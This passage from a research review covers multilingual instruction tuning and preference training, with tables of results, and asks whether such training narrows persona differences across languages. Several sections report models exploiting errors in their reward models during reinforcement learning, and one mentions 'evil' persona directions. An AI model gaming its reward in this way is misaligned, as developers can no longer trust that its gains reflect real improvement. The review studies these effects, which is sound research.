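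Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, used smaller shares. They started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 of them for each new language, adding Spanish first, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was about 90% English, became much more helpful outside English once Spanish made up 6.25% of the data. Scores leveled off with three languages, and languages absent from tuning did about as well as those included. The 70B version mostly leveled off at two. When the researchers fixed the number of non-English examples at 400, spreading them over more languages helped more than adding examples in the same few languages.

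Multilingual tuning did not consistently improve results on multiple-choice questions about common sense or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Those tests only require a letter or a label, so the model can't answer in the wrong language. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, Llama 2 replied in the right language, but its replies were mostly nonsense. A few examples had taught it to reply in Icelandic, for instance, but had not taught it much of the language.

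### How soon the gains level off

In later experiments, performance leveled off at hundreds of examples per language, not four. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, kept 10,000 English examples fixed and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to any answer in the wrong language. The table shows average ratings across eight languages, including three that were not in the training data (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese). Aya 23 is a family of multilingual models from Cohere.

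| Examples per added language | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 7B | 3.64 | 3.68 | 3.71 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Aya 23 35B | 4.26 | 4.32 | 4.34 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 2.95 |

The smaller Aya model improved until it had 400 examples per language, about 14% of its training data, though the first 100 made almost no difference. The larger model barely changed, because English examples alone had already produced most of its improvement. Small differences in the table mean little, since three English-only versions of Aya 23 7B, trained for different comparisons, averaged 3.64, 3.71 and 3.74.

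The 7B model needed about 13 times as much multilingual data to reach its peak in mathematics as in instruction following. Languages absent from training improved too, but the gap between them and the trained languages stayed about the same. Spanish and French examples alone did little for languages with other scripts, such as Arabic and Chinese.

Ji and Chen (2024) tested the most languages, in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* They trained 52 versions of BLOOM 7B, adding one language to the tuning data each time. On two of three commonsense reasoning tests, average accuracy kept rising well beyond a handful of languages, though by less and less. On the third, it fluctuated. Accuracy in a language missing from the tuning data usually improved little when many others were added. These tests have fixed answers, so they may miss improvements in open conversation,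 but the results are evidence against a general rule that three or four languages are enough.

### Replacing English examples or adding to them

Part of the disagreement comes from how the experiments introduced other languages. Shaham and colleagues and Kew and colleagues replaced English examples, which kept the dataset the same size, so a decline in English performance may only mean that the model had less English to learn from. Shimabucoro and colleagues and Ji and Chen kept the English data and added to it. This protects English performance, but an improvement may come from the extra training and not from the variety of languages.

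In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest controlled comparison of the second kind, with 220 training runs. They tuned five models of up to 8 billion parameters on 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program, such as a calculator. The data for each language were translations of the same examples, 10,000 of them for mathematics. The table compares training on English plus one other language with training on English alone.

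| Language of the test | Median gain, API calls (points) | Median gain, mathematics (points) | Share of comparisons in which two languages did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| Another non-English language | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% |

Adding one language therefore also improved performance in languages that were not in the data, though much less than in the added language. Performance in English improved too, whereas in Shaham and colleagues' experiment it got worse as English's share of the data fell. Including more languages, up to ten, generally helped or did no harm, except that the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got slightly worse at API calls after four or five languages.

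Training on several other languages could sometimes replace data in the test language. For Spanish and Japanese, the larger models trained on six or nine other languages did at least as well as models trained on English plus the test language. For Bengali and Swahili, training on nine other languages matched training that included the test language in 62.5% of cases and never beat it, so a developer who wants a model to perform well in Swahili should still collect some Swahili data.

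The two-language models had twice as many examples as the English-only ones, so the amount of data might explain the difference in results. Dhaliwal and colleagues reduced this problem by using translations, so that the second language added no new exercises, and by training every model until it stopped improving. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 English mathematics problems and measured its accuracy in 11 languages. They then added either 1,000 new English problems or Russian translations of the original ones.

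| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 English | 54.24 |
| 2,000 English | 55.82 |
| 1,000 English + 1,000 Russian | 57.87 |
| 3,000 English | 57.13 |
| 1,000 English + 1,000 Russian + 1,000 French | 58.38 |

Doubling the English data improved results by 1.6 points and adding Russian improved them by 3.6, so extra data could account for a little under half of the gain from adding Russian. With three portions of data, that share rises to 70%, and the advantage of mixing languages falls from 2.1 points to 1.3. Translations of the same problems also worked better than different problems in each language, so the model apparently benefits from seeing that two texts have the same solution. The advantage over extra English is modest and comes from one model on one kind of task.

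Most developers have plenty of English data and no reason to discard any, so adding multilingual data is more realistic than replacing some of the English data with it. Replacement better tests whether variety itself helps, though. Dang and colleagues have asked the same question about preference data.

### From instruction following to persona

These experiments measured helpfulness, correct solutions and valid commands, so none of them shows that a few examples would narrow a persona gap between languages. Shaham and colleagues' score cannot reveal such a gap even indirectly, because it compares models only within one language. An assistant that was encouraging in Hindi and exacting in Russian could score 50% in both if it did as well as the Hindi-tuned model in Hindi and the Russian-tuned model in Russian. Applying these results to persona requires explaining why so few examples are enough.

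The usual argument is that the examples bring out an ability the model already has. A model cannot learn Estonian from four examples, so it must have learned the language in pretraining and needed the examples only to learn how to use it. Kew and colleagues connect their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly selects a style of response. They suggest that a little multilingual data adds a simple rule of answering in the language of the request.

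The failures fit this explanation. Llama 2's pretraining data contained very little Icelandic, and tuning could not make up for the lack. Quechua was missing from both BLOOM's pretraining data and its tuning data, and Ji and Chen found that the tuned model's Quechua score stayed near the untuned model's however many other languages they added to the tuning data.

But the hypothesis does not hold for every model. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7B model pretrained largely on European languages. It did better with about 64,000 machine-generated examples per language than with 1,030 carefully chosen ones. Mixtral, a much larger model, did well with small sets. Dataset size explains only part of the 7B model's result, because 1,030 of the machine-generated examples also generally beat the chosen ones. Still, a small model may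 need far more than a handful of examples.

Candor may be an ability of this kind, since a model trained on Hindi film reviews and family quarrels can presumably write a frank Hindi sentence. Some evidence also suggests that models represent traits in ways that languages share. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged changes learned from English dialogue into Korean and Chinese models, which shifted those models' personalities in the intended direction. Yoo and colleagues cite work in which the internal directions associated with refusing a request were roughly parallel across 14 languages, and a finding that directions for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages. So, at least for some traits, the model does not have to learn everything again in each language.

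An assistant that can write frankly may still not do so unless asked. A persona gap is a difference in default behavior, and there are three reasons to doubt that a few ordinary examples would change that behavior.

1. Few examples show the trait. Every Finnish example shows the model that it should answer a Finnish request in Finnish. Candor appears only when there is something unwelcome to say. If one request in ten offers such an occasion, 40 examples contain about four, and at least seven of the eleven languages get none.

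2. The new behavior may have a rival. A base model has no settled habit of answering requests, so the first examples meet little resistance. If Hindi pretraining text favors encouragement, a few candid answers have to outweigh that tendency each time the model responds to someone's poem.

3. Current assistants have probably had more than this already. Developers of models such as Claude and Qwen almost certainly use far more than 40 non-English examples in post-training, yet both models show differences between languages. Ordinary multilingual data evidently does not remove the gap. Examples chosen to show a particular trait might do better.

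An experiment could distinguish unlocking a trait from learning it, starting with a test of whether the trait is present before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a suitable method for OLMo 3 7B, which has published pretraining checkpoints. The researchers extract a direction for a trait from a checkpoint, add it to the model's activations, and have a judge score how much more strongly the answers express the trait. They also test directions from pretraining in the finished model. Repeating this with Hindi and Swahili prompts would show whether a direction for candor exists in those languages and when it appears.

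The second step is to repeat Shaham and colleagues' experiment but measure candor separately from quality. Every model would start from the same base and train on English examples of candor, with 1%, 10% or 50% of them replaced by translations. Researchers would then test the models in languages both inside and outside the training data. Control models would get the same number of non-English examples with no particular character, to show whether any multilingual data would have the same effect.

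If the model can already be candid in every language and needs only a little training to show it, a 1% share of multilingual data should close most of the gap, even in languages missing from that data. If the model has to learn candor separately in each language, the gap should close gradually as the share grows, and mainly in the languages with examples. English examples alone might also close the gap, which would make multilingual data unnecessary for this purpose. A few character training experiments have directly tested this kind of transfer between languages.

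The test would need more answers than most of these studies collected. Suppose the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the differences Anthropic found between its own models. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about 400 independent answers in each language. To show that training has closed the gap, it needs about 800 in each language from both the trained model and the control. Chen and colleagues used 50 prompts per language and Kew and colleagues used 300, enough to notice a model answering in the wrong language but too few to detect a slight change in its candor.

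## Preference training in many languages

A preference pair can isolate a difference in manner, such as that between honest criticism and empty praise, which a single instruction-tuning example leaves implicit. Preference data should therefore change a persona more directly than instruction tuning does. So far, however, researchers have mostly used multilingual preference data to improve the quality of answers, and none of the main experiments measured the assistant's persona.

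### Okapi

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) carried out preference training in 26 languages other than English, the first such work on open models. They had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English requests and answers, of which 52,000 came from the Alpaca set and the rest were generated by the same method. They produced the Nepali model, for example, in four steps.

1. They tuned a base model on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples.
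2. The tuned model wrote four answers to each of 42,000 other Nepali requests.
3. ChatGPT translated the requests and answers into English and ranked the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness.
4. They trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on the remaining 64,000 requests.

The ranked answers were therefore the model's own, although the requests came from English. But the answers were ranked in English, and translation can turn a clumsy Nepali sentence into a smooth English one, so the naturalness score is a poor measure of how natural the Nepali is.

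Lai and colleagues compared these models with models that received only instruction tuning, on all 158,000 examples. They used three multiple-choice test sets that ChatGPT had translated: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (academic knowledge). The table gives average accuracy over the languages tested.

| Base model and test | Before tuning (%) | Instruction tuning only (%) | With preference training (%) |
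|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B, ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM 7B, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM 7B, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

Preference training raised scores by about two points on two of the tests and barely changed them on MMLU. In the seven languages with the least web text, BLOOM scored only 25.6% on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%. None of the tests required the models to write anything, so the effect on open-ended answers, let alone on persona, is unknown.

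Within a year, multilingual models with no preference training were outperforming Okapi's. Dang and colleagues suspect that the translated data was the cause. It may have been, but BLOOM and LLaMA were also weak starting points, and Lai and colleagues trained a separate model for each language, so no language could benefit from data in another. The later models differed in all of these respects, so their success does not show that translation in particular was the cause.

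Multilingual preference data still usually comes from translation. *CAPO* (2025) observes that most earlier methods relied on translation and often carried over wording and biases from the source language. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still trains on Okapi's rankings.

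### Pairs designed to discourage translated wording

Dang and colleagues tried to use the weakness of translated text as a training signal. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, and translated them into 22 other languages with NLLB, an open translation model. They then collected two answers to each prompt. Command, a Cohere model that works mainly in English, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated the result. Command R+, a newer Cohere model trained for many languages, answered directly in the language of the prompt. A Cohere reward model chose between the two answers, and, as noted earlier, the translated one lost 91% of the time.

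The model they trained was Aya 23 8B, which had received instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference training, so any change had to come from the new stage. They prepared four sets of training prompts:

- 50,000 in English
- 50,000 in five languages, with 10,000 each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese
- 50,000 in all 23 languages, about 2,200 in each
- 230,000 in all 23 languages, 10,000 in each

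On each set they trained one model with DPO and one with an on-policy method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's other answers to the same prompt. Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt. In that case, if R₁ and R₂ are the scores, including a penalty for drifting from the original model, the change to the model's weights is proportional to

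½ × (R₁ − R₂) × [ ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ]

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make answer y to prompt x more probable. If the scores are 3 and 1, training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second, each with weight 1. If the scores are equal, nothing changes. Unlike DPO, the method takes account of how much better one answer scored, not only of which one was better.

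### Wins, ties and losses

For the main test, each trained model and the original Aya 23 8B answered the same 200 prompts in each of the 23 languages, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better answer or declared a tie. The table gives averages over the languages.

| Method | Training prompts | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50,000, English | 43.3 | 16.1 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
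| DPO | 50,000, 5 languages | 43.8 | 17.1 | 39.1 | 4.7 |
| DPO | 50,000, 23 languages | 47.0 | 15.9 | 37.1 | 9.9 |
| DPO | 230,000, 23 languages | 50.2 | 10.8 | 39.0 | 11.2 |
| RLOO | 50,000, English | 46.4 | 14.7 | 38.9 | 7.5 |
| RLOO | 50,000, 5 languages | 54.4 | 9.8 | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| RLOO | 50,000, 23 languages | 54.0 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| RLOO | 230,000, 23 languages | 53.4 | 9.6 | 37.0 | 16.4 |

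All eight models won more often than they lost, but four won fewer than half of their comparisons because some were ties. The last column is therefore a better guide than the win rate. With 4,600 comparisons per model, its margin of error is almost 3 points, and probably larger because the prompts in different languages are translations of one another. For RLOO, the gain from training on more than English is solid, but the differences among its three multilingual models are too small to interpret.

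On a second task, summarizing news articles in 15 languages, RLOO kept improving with more languages. Its win rate rose from 58.0% with English prompts to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with all 23, while its loss rate fell from 35.8% to 30.2% and then to 25.3%. Whether five languages are enough seems to depend on the task.

The judge, GPT-4, is known to favor longer answers, so it may have rewarded length as well as quality. The original model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, those of the best RLOO model 171, and those of the best DPO model 234. DPO's results on this task are therefore probably more inflated than RLOO's. Length is also one of the few aspects of manner that the experiment recorded, and DPO unintentionally increased it by 70%.

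Results varied by language. After DPO on all 230,000 prompts, the model lost more often than it won in Spanish (50.0% to 39.5%), but it gained in the other 22 languages. The corresponding RLOO model gained in every language, with leads from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. However, it got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, so Dang and colleagues had to use an early version. They suggest that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, which are more likely to appear when training covers more prompts in more languages.

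They also report that multilingual data improved performance in English under RLOO but, with the number of prompts fixed, hurt it under DPO once all 23 languages were included. Each result depends on only 200 English prompts, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so neither is well established.

### Languages absent from preference training

The experiment's most cited result concerns languages that a model met in earlier training but not in preference training.

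| Method | Preference training in | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English | 42.9 | 16.2 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 5 languages | 43.3 | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| RLOO | English | 46.3 | 14.4 | 39.3 |
| RLOO | 5 languages | 54.9 | 9.6 | 35.5 |

The average for the English-trained models covers 22 languages absent from their training data. The average for the five-language models covers only 18, because those models also trained on Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. This difference in coverage cannot explain RLOO's rise from 46.3% to 54.9%. If the English-trained model had averaged 54.9% on the same 18 languages, its win rate in the other four would have had to be only about 8%.

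The published averages also imply that the five-language RLOO model won about 52.6% of comparisons in the languages it was trained on, slightly less than in other languages, so training on prompts in a language gave that language no visible advantage. With DPO, in contrast, adding four languages to the training made almost no difference in the languages left out.

RLOO did not use the pairs of direct and translated answers. It needed only the prompts and the reward model, because Aya 23 wrote the answers itself. The paper's strongest evidence for transfer therefore comes from combining prompts in several languages with a multilingual reward model. It does not show that training on the pairs works, and the method that did learn from them showed very little transfer.

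### Weak points in the design

The 91% figure reflects both the effect of translation and a difference between models, because the translated answer always came from the older and less multilingual model. A translated answer from Command R+ would probably have lost to a direct one less often. The English pairs could help separate the two effects, since neither answer was translated. If Command R+ also won about 91% of those, translation would explain little of the result. A cleaner design would have one model answer each prompt twice, once in English for translation and once directly in the target language.

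A model can learn either difference through DPO, so this one may have learned to avoid translated wording, to imitate Command R+, or both. Imitation is a nuisance for persona work because the trained assistant could adopt Command R+'s manner along with its fluency.

Dang and colleagues used different models as reward model and judge, and checked that the two agreed. The reward model, from Cohere, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, picked the same answer 87.3% of the time on average. However, the answers in this check came from Command and Command R+, as in the training data. If Command R+ won about as often in the check as in the training data, always choosing Command R+ would have matched the reward model's picks about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. The check does not show that the two models agree when the answers are closer in quality, such as two fluent answers that differ in tone.

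The test prompts were translations too. Human editors had corrected the machine translation in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, but not in the other languages. A model trained on translated prompts may do better on translated test prompts than on what people write in Turkish. The test set also leaves out prompts with cultural or geographic references, which tends to remove the questions most likely to bring out different values, such as those about families or local customs.

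### Pairs from the model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) removed the difference in authorship by having the model write both answers in every pair. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and trained two models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. Each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language, and a reward model scored them.

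The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one whose score lay closest to

mean − 2 × standard deviation

of the 64 scores. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, for example, the rejected answer is the one nearest to 4. Earlier work in English had found that this worked better than rejecting the very worst answer. DPO then trained the model on the resulting pairs.

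The reward model was trained only on English preferences, although its underlying language model was multilingual. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough because DPO uses only the order of two answers. If the reward model scores every Danish answer five points too low, the best Danish answer still ranks first. The reward model does have to rank answers sensibly within each language. On a translated benchmark in 23 languages, it picked the better of two answers 88.2% of the time.

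On open-ended prompts about coding, creative writing and mathematics, the results support them. With Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, the trained models beat their original versions in all seven languages, with win rates of 53.8 to 58.4% for EuroLLM and 55.5 to 66.3% for Aya. These figures count ties as half a win and correct for length, so 50% means no change. With a second judge, Magistral, the trained EuroLLM still beat its original in every language, but Aya's win rate fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The reward model was built on a Qwen model, so the first judge may share its preferences. Magistral is also a less accurate judge, which would pull its win rates toward 50%.

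Changes on benchmarks of knowledge, comprehension and similar skills were much smaller. The table shows these changes for EuroLLM under four ways of building the DPO pairs. In the last column, the Aya model wrote the answers.

| Test language (change in points) | Own answers, test language only | Own answers, English only | Own answers, all languages | Aya's answers, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
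| Danish | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translating the prompts helped and that a model needs to be trained on its own answers. Both claims are stronger than the results support. Training with prompts in the test language beat training with English prompts by about half a point on average, but English prompts did slightly better when Italian, which had only three test sets, was excluded. In another variant, which matched the prompt's language to the rejected answer instead of the preferred one, Italian rose by 7.3 points while all the other languages fell, so the Italian scores are unreliable. Training on the model's own answers beat training on Aya's by only a few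 tenths of a point on average, and Aya was a smaller model whose answers may simply have been worse.

The clearer benefit is that the method did little damage to EuroLLM's scores. DPO on the model's own answers never lowered them by more than 1.3 points, whereas instruction tuning on translated answers in all the languages lowered them by 3.8 to 9.9. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which this training did not include, the scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. All the languages tested are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the evidence for relying on an English-trained reward model does not yet extend to Hindi or Thai.

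### Whether on-policy training is better

Dang and colleagues concluded that on-policy training is better than training on fixed pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo compared their RLOO and DPO models, RLOO won by 51.4% to 38.8% after training in five languages, though only by 44.2% to 40.3% after training in English. But the two methods differed both in where the answers came from and in whether they stayed fixed. The DPO model was trained on a fixed set of other models' answers, while the RLOO model was trained on its own answers, which changed as it improved.

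The model writes CROCO's preference pairs itself, but they stay fixed during training, so they separate the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of constantly updating them. Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with a version of DPO that generates new answers throughout training. On Danish benchmarks, the fixed pairs improved EuroLLM by about 0.6 points, while the updated ones left it within 0.2 points of where it began. Zhang and colleagues attribute the updated version's failure to a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, since RLOO also used an outside reward model and usually gained from it. The test covered one language and used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so it only shows that constant updating does not always help. Part of RLOO's advantage may have come from using the model's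 own answers, which a developer can also do with DPO using less computation.

### Transfer in a larger experiment

Transfer between languages has been more reliable. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, each in 11 languages separately and in all 11 together. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an on-policy method similar to RLOO, with eight answers per prompt. The tasks were mathematics and logic puzzles with answers that a program can check, so the training needed no reward model or preference data.

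The table shows how much the models improved, on average, on new puzzles of the kinds they had trained on. All the training runs were equally long, so the mixed run had about one-eleventh as many prompts in each language as the single-language run.

| Test language | Trained in that language (points) | Trained in English (points) | Trained in 11 languages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
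| German | 26.4 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

Training in English alone produced most of the improvement in German and French, but only a little over half of it in Swahili. Spanish training did even better for French, at 24.6 points. Compared with English-only training, the mixed run did about 2 points better on average across the ten other languages and about 2 points worse in English. These results support the finding by Dang and colleagues that training in several languages transfers better than training in English alone, though the advantage is smaller here. They do not support the finding that English benefits from the mixture, or the impression that a language's own prompts are unnecessary. Swahili and Telugu, where own-language training mattered most, were not among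 the 23 languages Dang and colleagues tested.

The training method probably made transfer between languages easier. In these runs, the model earned an extra reward for correct answers if it reasoned in English, whatever the language of the puzzle, and about 90% of its reasoning was in English. Solving a French puzzle by reasoning in English takes much the same skill as solving an English one. Tone and candor have to appear in the French answer itself, so a persona may transfer less readily than puzzle solving.

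Dobler and colleagues also found that training in one language can damage performance in others. After training in Swahili or Telugu, post-trained Qwen3 models got much worse at some puzzles with English content but kept their performance in the training language. On hard mathematics, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 in the others, even though its scores on easy mathematics rose slightly. Including English prompts reduced such losses, and English-only training mostly avoided them. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which Dang and colleagues used but these runs did not, might have limited the damage. Still, a developer who adjusts a finished assistant's persona in one language faces a similar risk, and would need to test the persona in languages not used in the training.

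### From better answers to expressed values

Dang and colleagues told their judge to assess whether an answer was in the right language, did what the user requested, made sense and was fluent. The instructions did not mention warmth, candor or values, so these win rates, like the scores of Shaham and colleagues, cannot show whether an assistant's persona differs between languages.

Preference training could instill a trait without narrowing the gap between languages. Suppose a judge rates candor from 0 to 10, and a model's Hindi answers range from 2 to 4 while its Russian answers range from 6 to 8. A reward model that favors candor will score the answers near 4 highest in Hindi and those near 8 highest in Russian. Answers in both languages become more candid, and the difference between them stays at about 4 points. Preference pairs that compare answers only within a language contain no information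 about that difference.

To close the gap, the reward would have to favor the same level of candor in every language. If the target were 6, training would make the Russian answers less candid and the Hindi ones more candid. A fixed set of pairs might not be enough, because the model's first Hindi answers never score above 4. Answers generated in later rounds could get closer to the target, so updating the pairs during training may matter more for persona than it did for benchmark scores in Danish.

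*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) examines models before and after training on political views. Opinions trained in English carried over to the other Western languages tested. Earlier work on cultural training, which included non-Western languages, had found differences between languages after training, so the result may depend on the languages or the subject. The finding still makes it plausible that preference training in one language can shift the values an assistant expresses in another. But if opinions shift by the same amount in every language, any gap that existed before training will remain.

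## What translation does to training data

Most of the multilingual training data in these experiments began as English text. Translation is the cheapest way to get the same requests and answers in dozens of languages, but it also changes them, and a model trained on the translations learns those changes. The best-known change is translationese, the unnatural wording that translation leaves in a text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) traces the term to the linguist Gellerstam, who introduced it in 1986 for the work of human translators. Translated texts tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than texts originally written in the language, and they keep traces of the source language. These traces are so regular that simple programs can distinguish translated text from native text more reliably than professional translators can, and can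 also identify the source language.

### Wording, content and formality

Unnatural wording is one of three kinds of damage that translation does to training data. A common Swedish rendering of "let us take a look" is *Låt oss ta en titt*, which is grammatical, but *Kom så kollar vi* ("come, then we'll check") sounds more natural. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark overly literal passages in translations by several language models. Such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 45% of the English–Chinese documents and 51% of the German–English ones. They were also common in a standard dataset for training translation models, so the models had partly learned to translate too literally from their training examples.

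Translation also imports cultural content. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, illustrate this with a request about Thanksgiving. If the German version keeps the English word, the answer lists typical American dishes, but if it uses *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, the answer lists bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes. Even then, the request is about a holiday that matters less to Germans than Christmas does.

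The third kind of damage is to politeness and formality. English has one word for "you", while French has the informal *tu* and the formal *vous*. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) points out that a single English sentence often doesn't contain enough information to choose between "Où es-tu?" and "Où êtes-vous?" ("Where are you?"). *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) explains that the choice depends on the relationship between the speakers, which Japanese and Korean also express through honorifics. English training data rarely records that relationship, so the translator has to invent one.

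### *Du* or *Sie*

Suppose the English data contains this answer to the user whose brother forgot her birthday: "You could tell your brother that it hurt you. Do you want help with the wording?" A German translator can write either of these:

- Formal: *Sie könnten Ihrem Bruder sagen, dass es Sie verletzt hat. Möchten Sie Hilfe beim Formulieren?*
- Informal: *Du könntest deinem Bruder sagen, dass es dich verletzt hat. Möchtest du Hilfe beim Formulieren?*

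The formal and informal German versions are both idiomatic and give the same advice, but six of the fifteen words differ. Most adults in Germany would expect the formal version from a doctor or a bank and the informal one from a friend. If the translator habitually writes *Sie*, the trained assistant will probably sound more distant in German than in English, which nobody intended.

Users notice formality. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) cites an earlier study in which participants called an informal chatbot "friendly", "kind" and "warm" and a formal one "boring" and "rigorous". Those words are close to the two ends of Anthropic's Warmth vs. Rigor axis, so some of what looks like a difference in values between languages could be a difference in forms of address. But the chatbots differed in overall conversational style and the participants were fairly young, so the study doesn't show that a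 pronoun alone has this effect.

The choice between formal and informal pronouns can also be arbitrary. In *DiaBLa* (2019), a collection of English–French chats held through machine translation, one system used *tu* or *vous* in two consecutive sentences 134 times, and switched between them in 58 of those cases. Current language models can translate a whole answer at once and should be more consistent, but small cues may still affect which pronoun they choose. In *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022), putting "Your majesty:" before English sentences made Google Translate use formal pronouns more often in all five languages tested.

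If the preferred answers happen to use *du* more often than the rejected ones, DPO will also train the assistant to use it. If the choice is random, training favors neither form, but the assistant may learn to address the same user both ways.

Formality can also complicate measurement. Won and Hu gave their models the one-word instruction "Respond.", which became the formal *Beantworten Sie.* in German and *Responda.* in Spanish. The German is also slightly wrong, because *beantworten* normally needs an object. A model that matches the user's formality might therefore answer more stiffly in German than in English for reasons unrelated to its persona.

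### Training without translated answers in Norwegian

A developer can avoid unnatural wording by never training the model on translated answers. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. Norwegian already had good base models but no manually written instruction data.

1. They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of the base model Mistral Nemo 12B with further pretraining on Norwegian text.
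2. They tuned it once on the 1,000 English examples in LIMA. This taught it to respond to requests without showing it any unnatural Norwegian.
3. They machine-translated the requests from No Robots, an English instruction dataset. The model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each request.
4. The official instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo scored every answer from 1 to 10, with the original English answer as a guide. Reinforcement learning then made the better answers more likely.

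Like RLOO, the last step compared each answer's score with those of the model's other answers to the same request. The researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the eight scores and added the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

For comparison, the researchers took the same model after step 2 and tuned it on the No Robots answers, translated with Tower-Plus, a strong translation model with 72 billion parameters. Five native speakers then compared answers to 100 Norwegian requests, judging only fluency and ignoring accuracy, completeness and length. Counting ties as half a win, the on-policy model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model tuned on translations. With 100 requests, the margin of error is about 7 points. The speakers rated about a third of the pairs equal and preferred the on-policy model in about three quarters of the rest.

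Mistral Nemo, the judge, wrote much worse Norwegian than the model it trained, and lost to that model in 91.8% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which had agreed with the speakers' shared preferences in 85.5% of cases. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but the models they trained all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the correlation between the judges' scores and the trained models' scores was only 0.067. The model had learned good Norwegian in pretraining, and training on its own answers did not push it toward worse Norwegian.

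The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because the two models also differed in who wrote the answers and in the training method. Tuning a third model on answers written by Norwegians would have separated these effects, but no such dataset existed. An ablation comes closer, because the researchers changed only the 1,000 examples in step 2 and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

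| Examples used in step 2 | Fluency after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| English, one pass | 94.2 |
| English, two passes | 93.2 |
| English, four passes | 92.8 |
| Translated into Norwegian, one pass | 91.0 |

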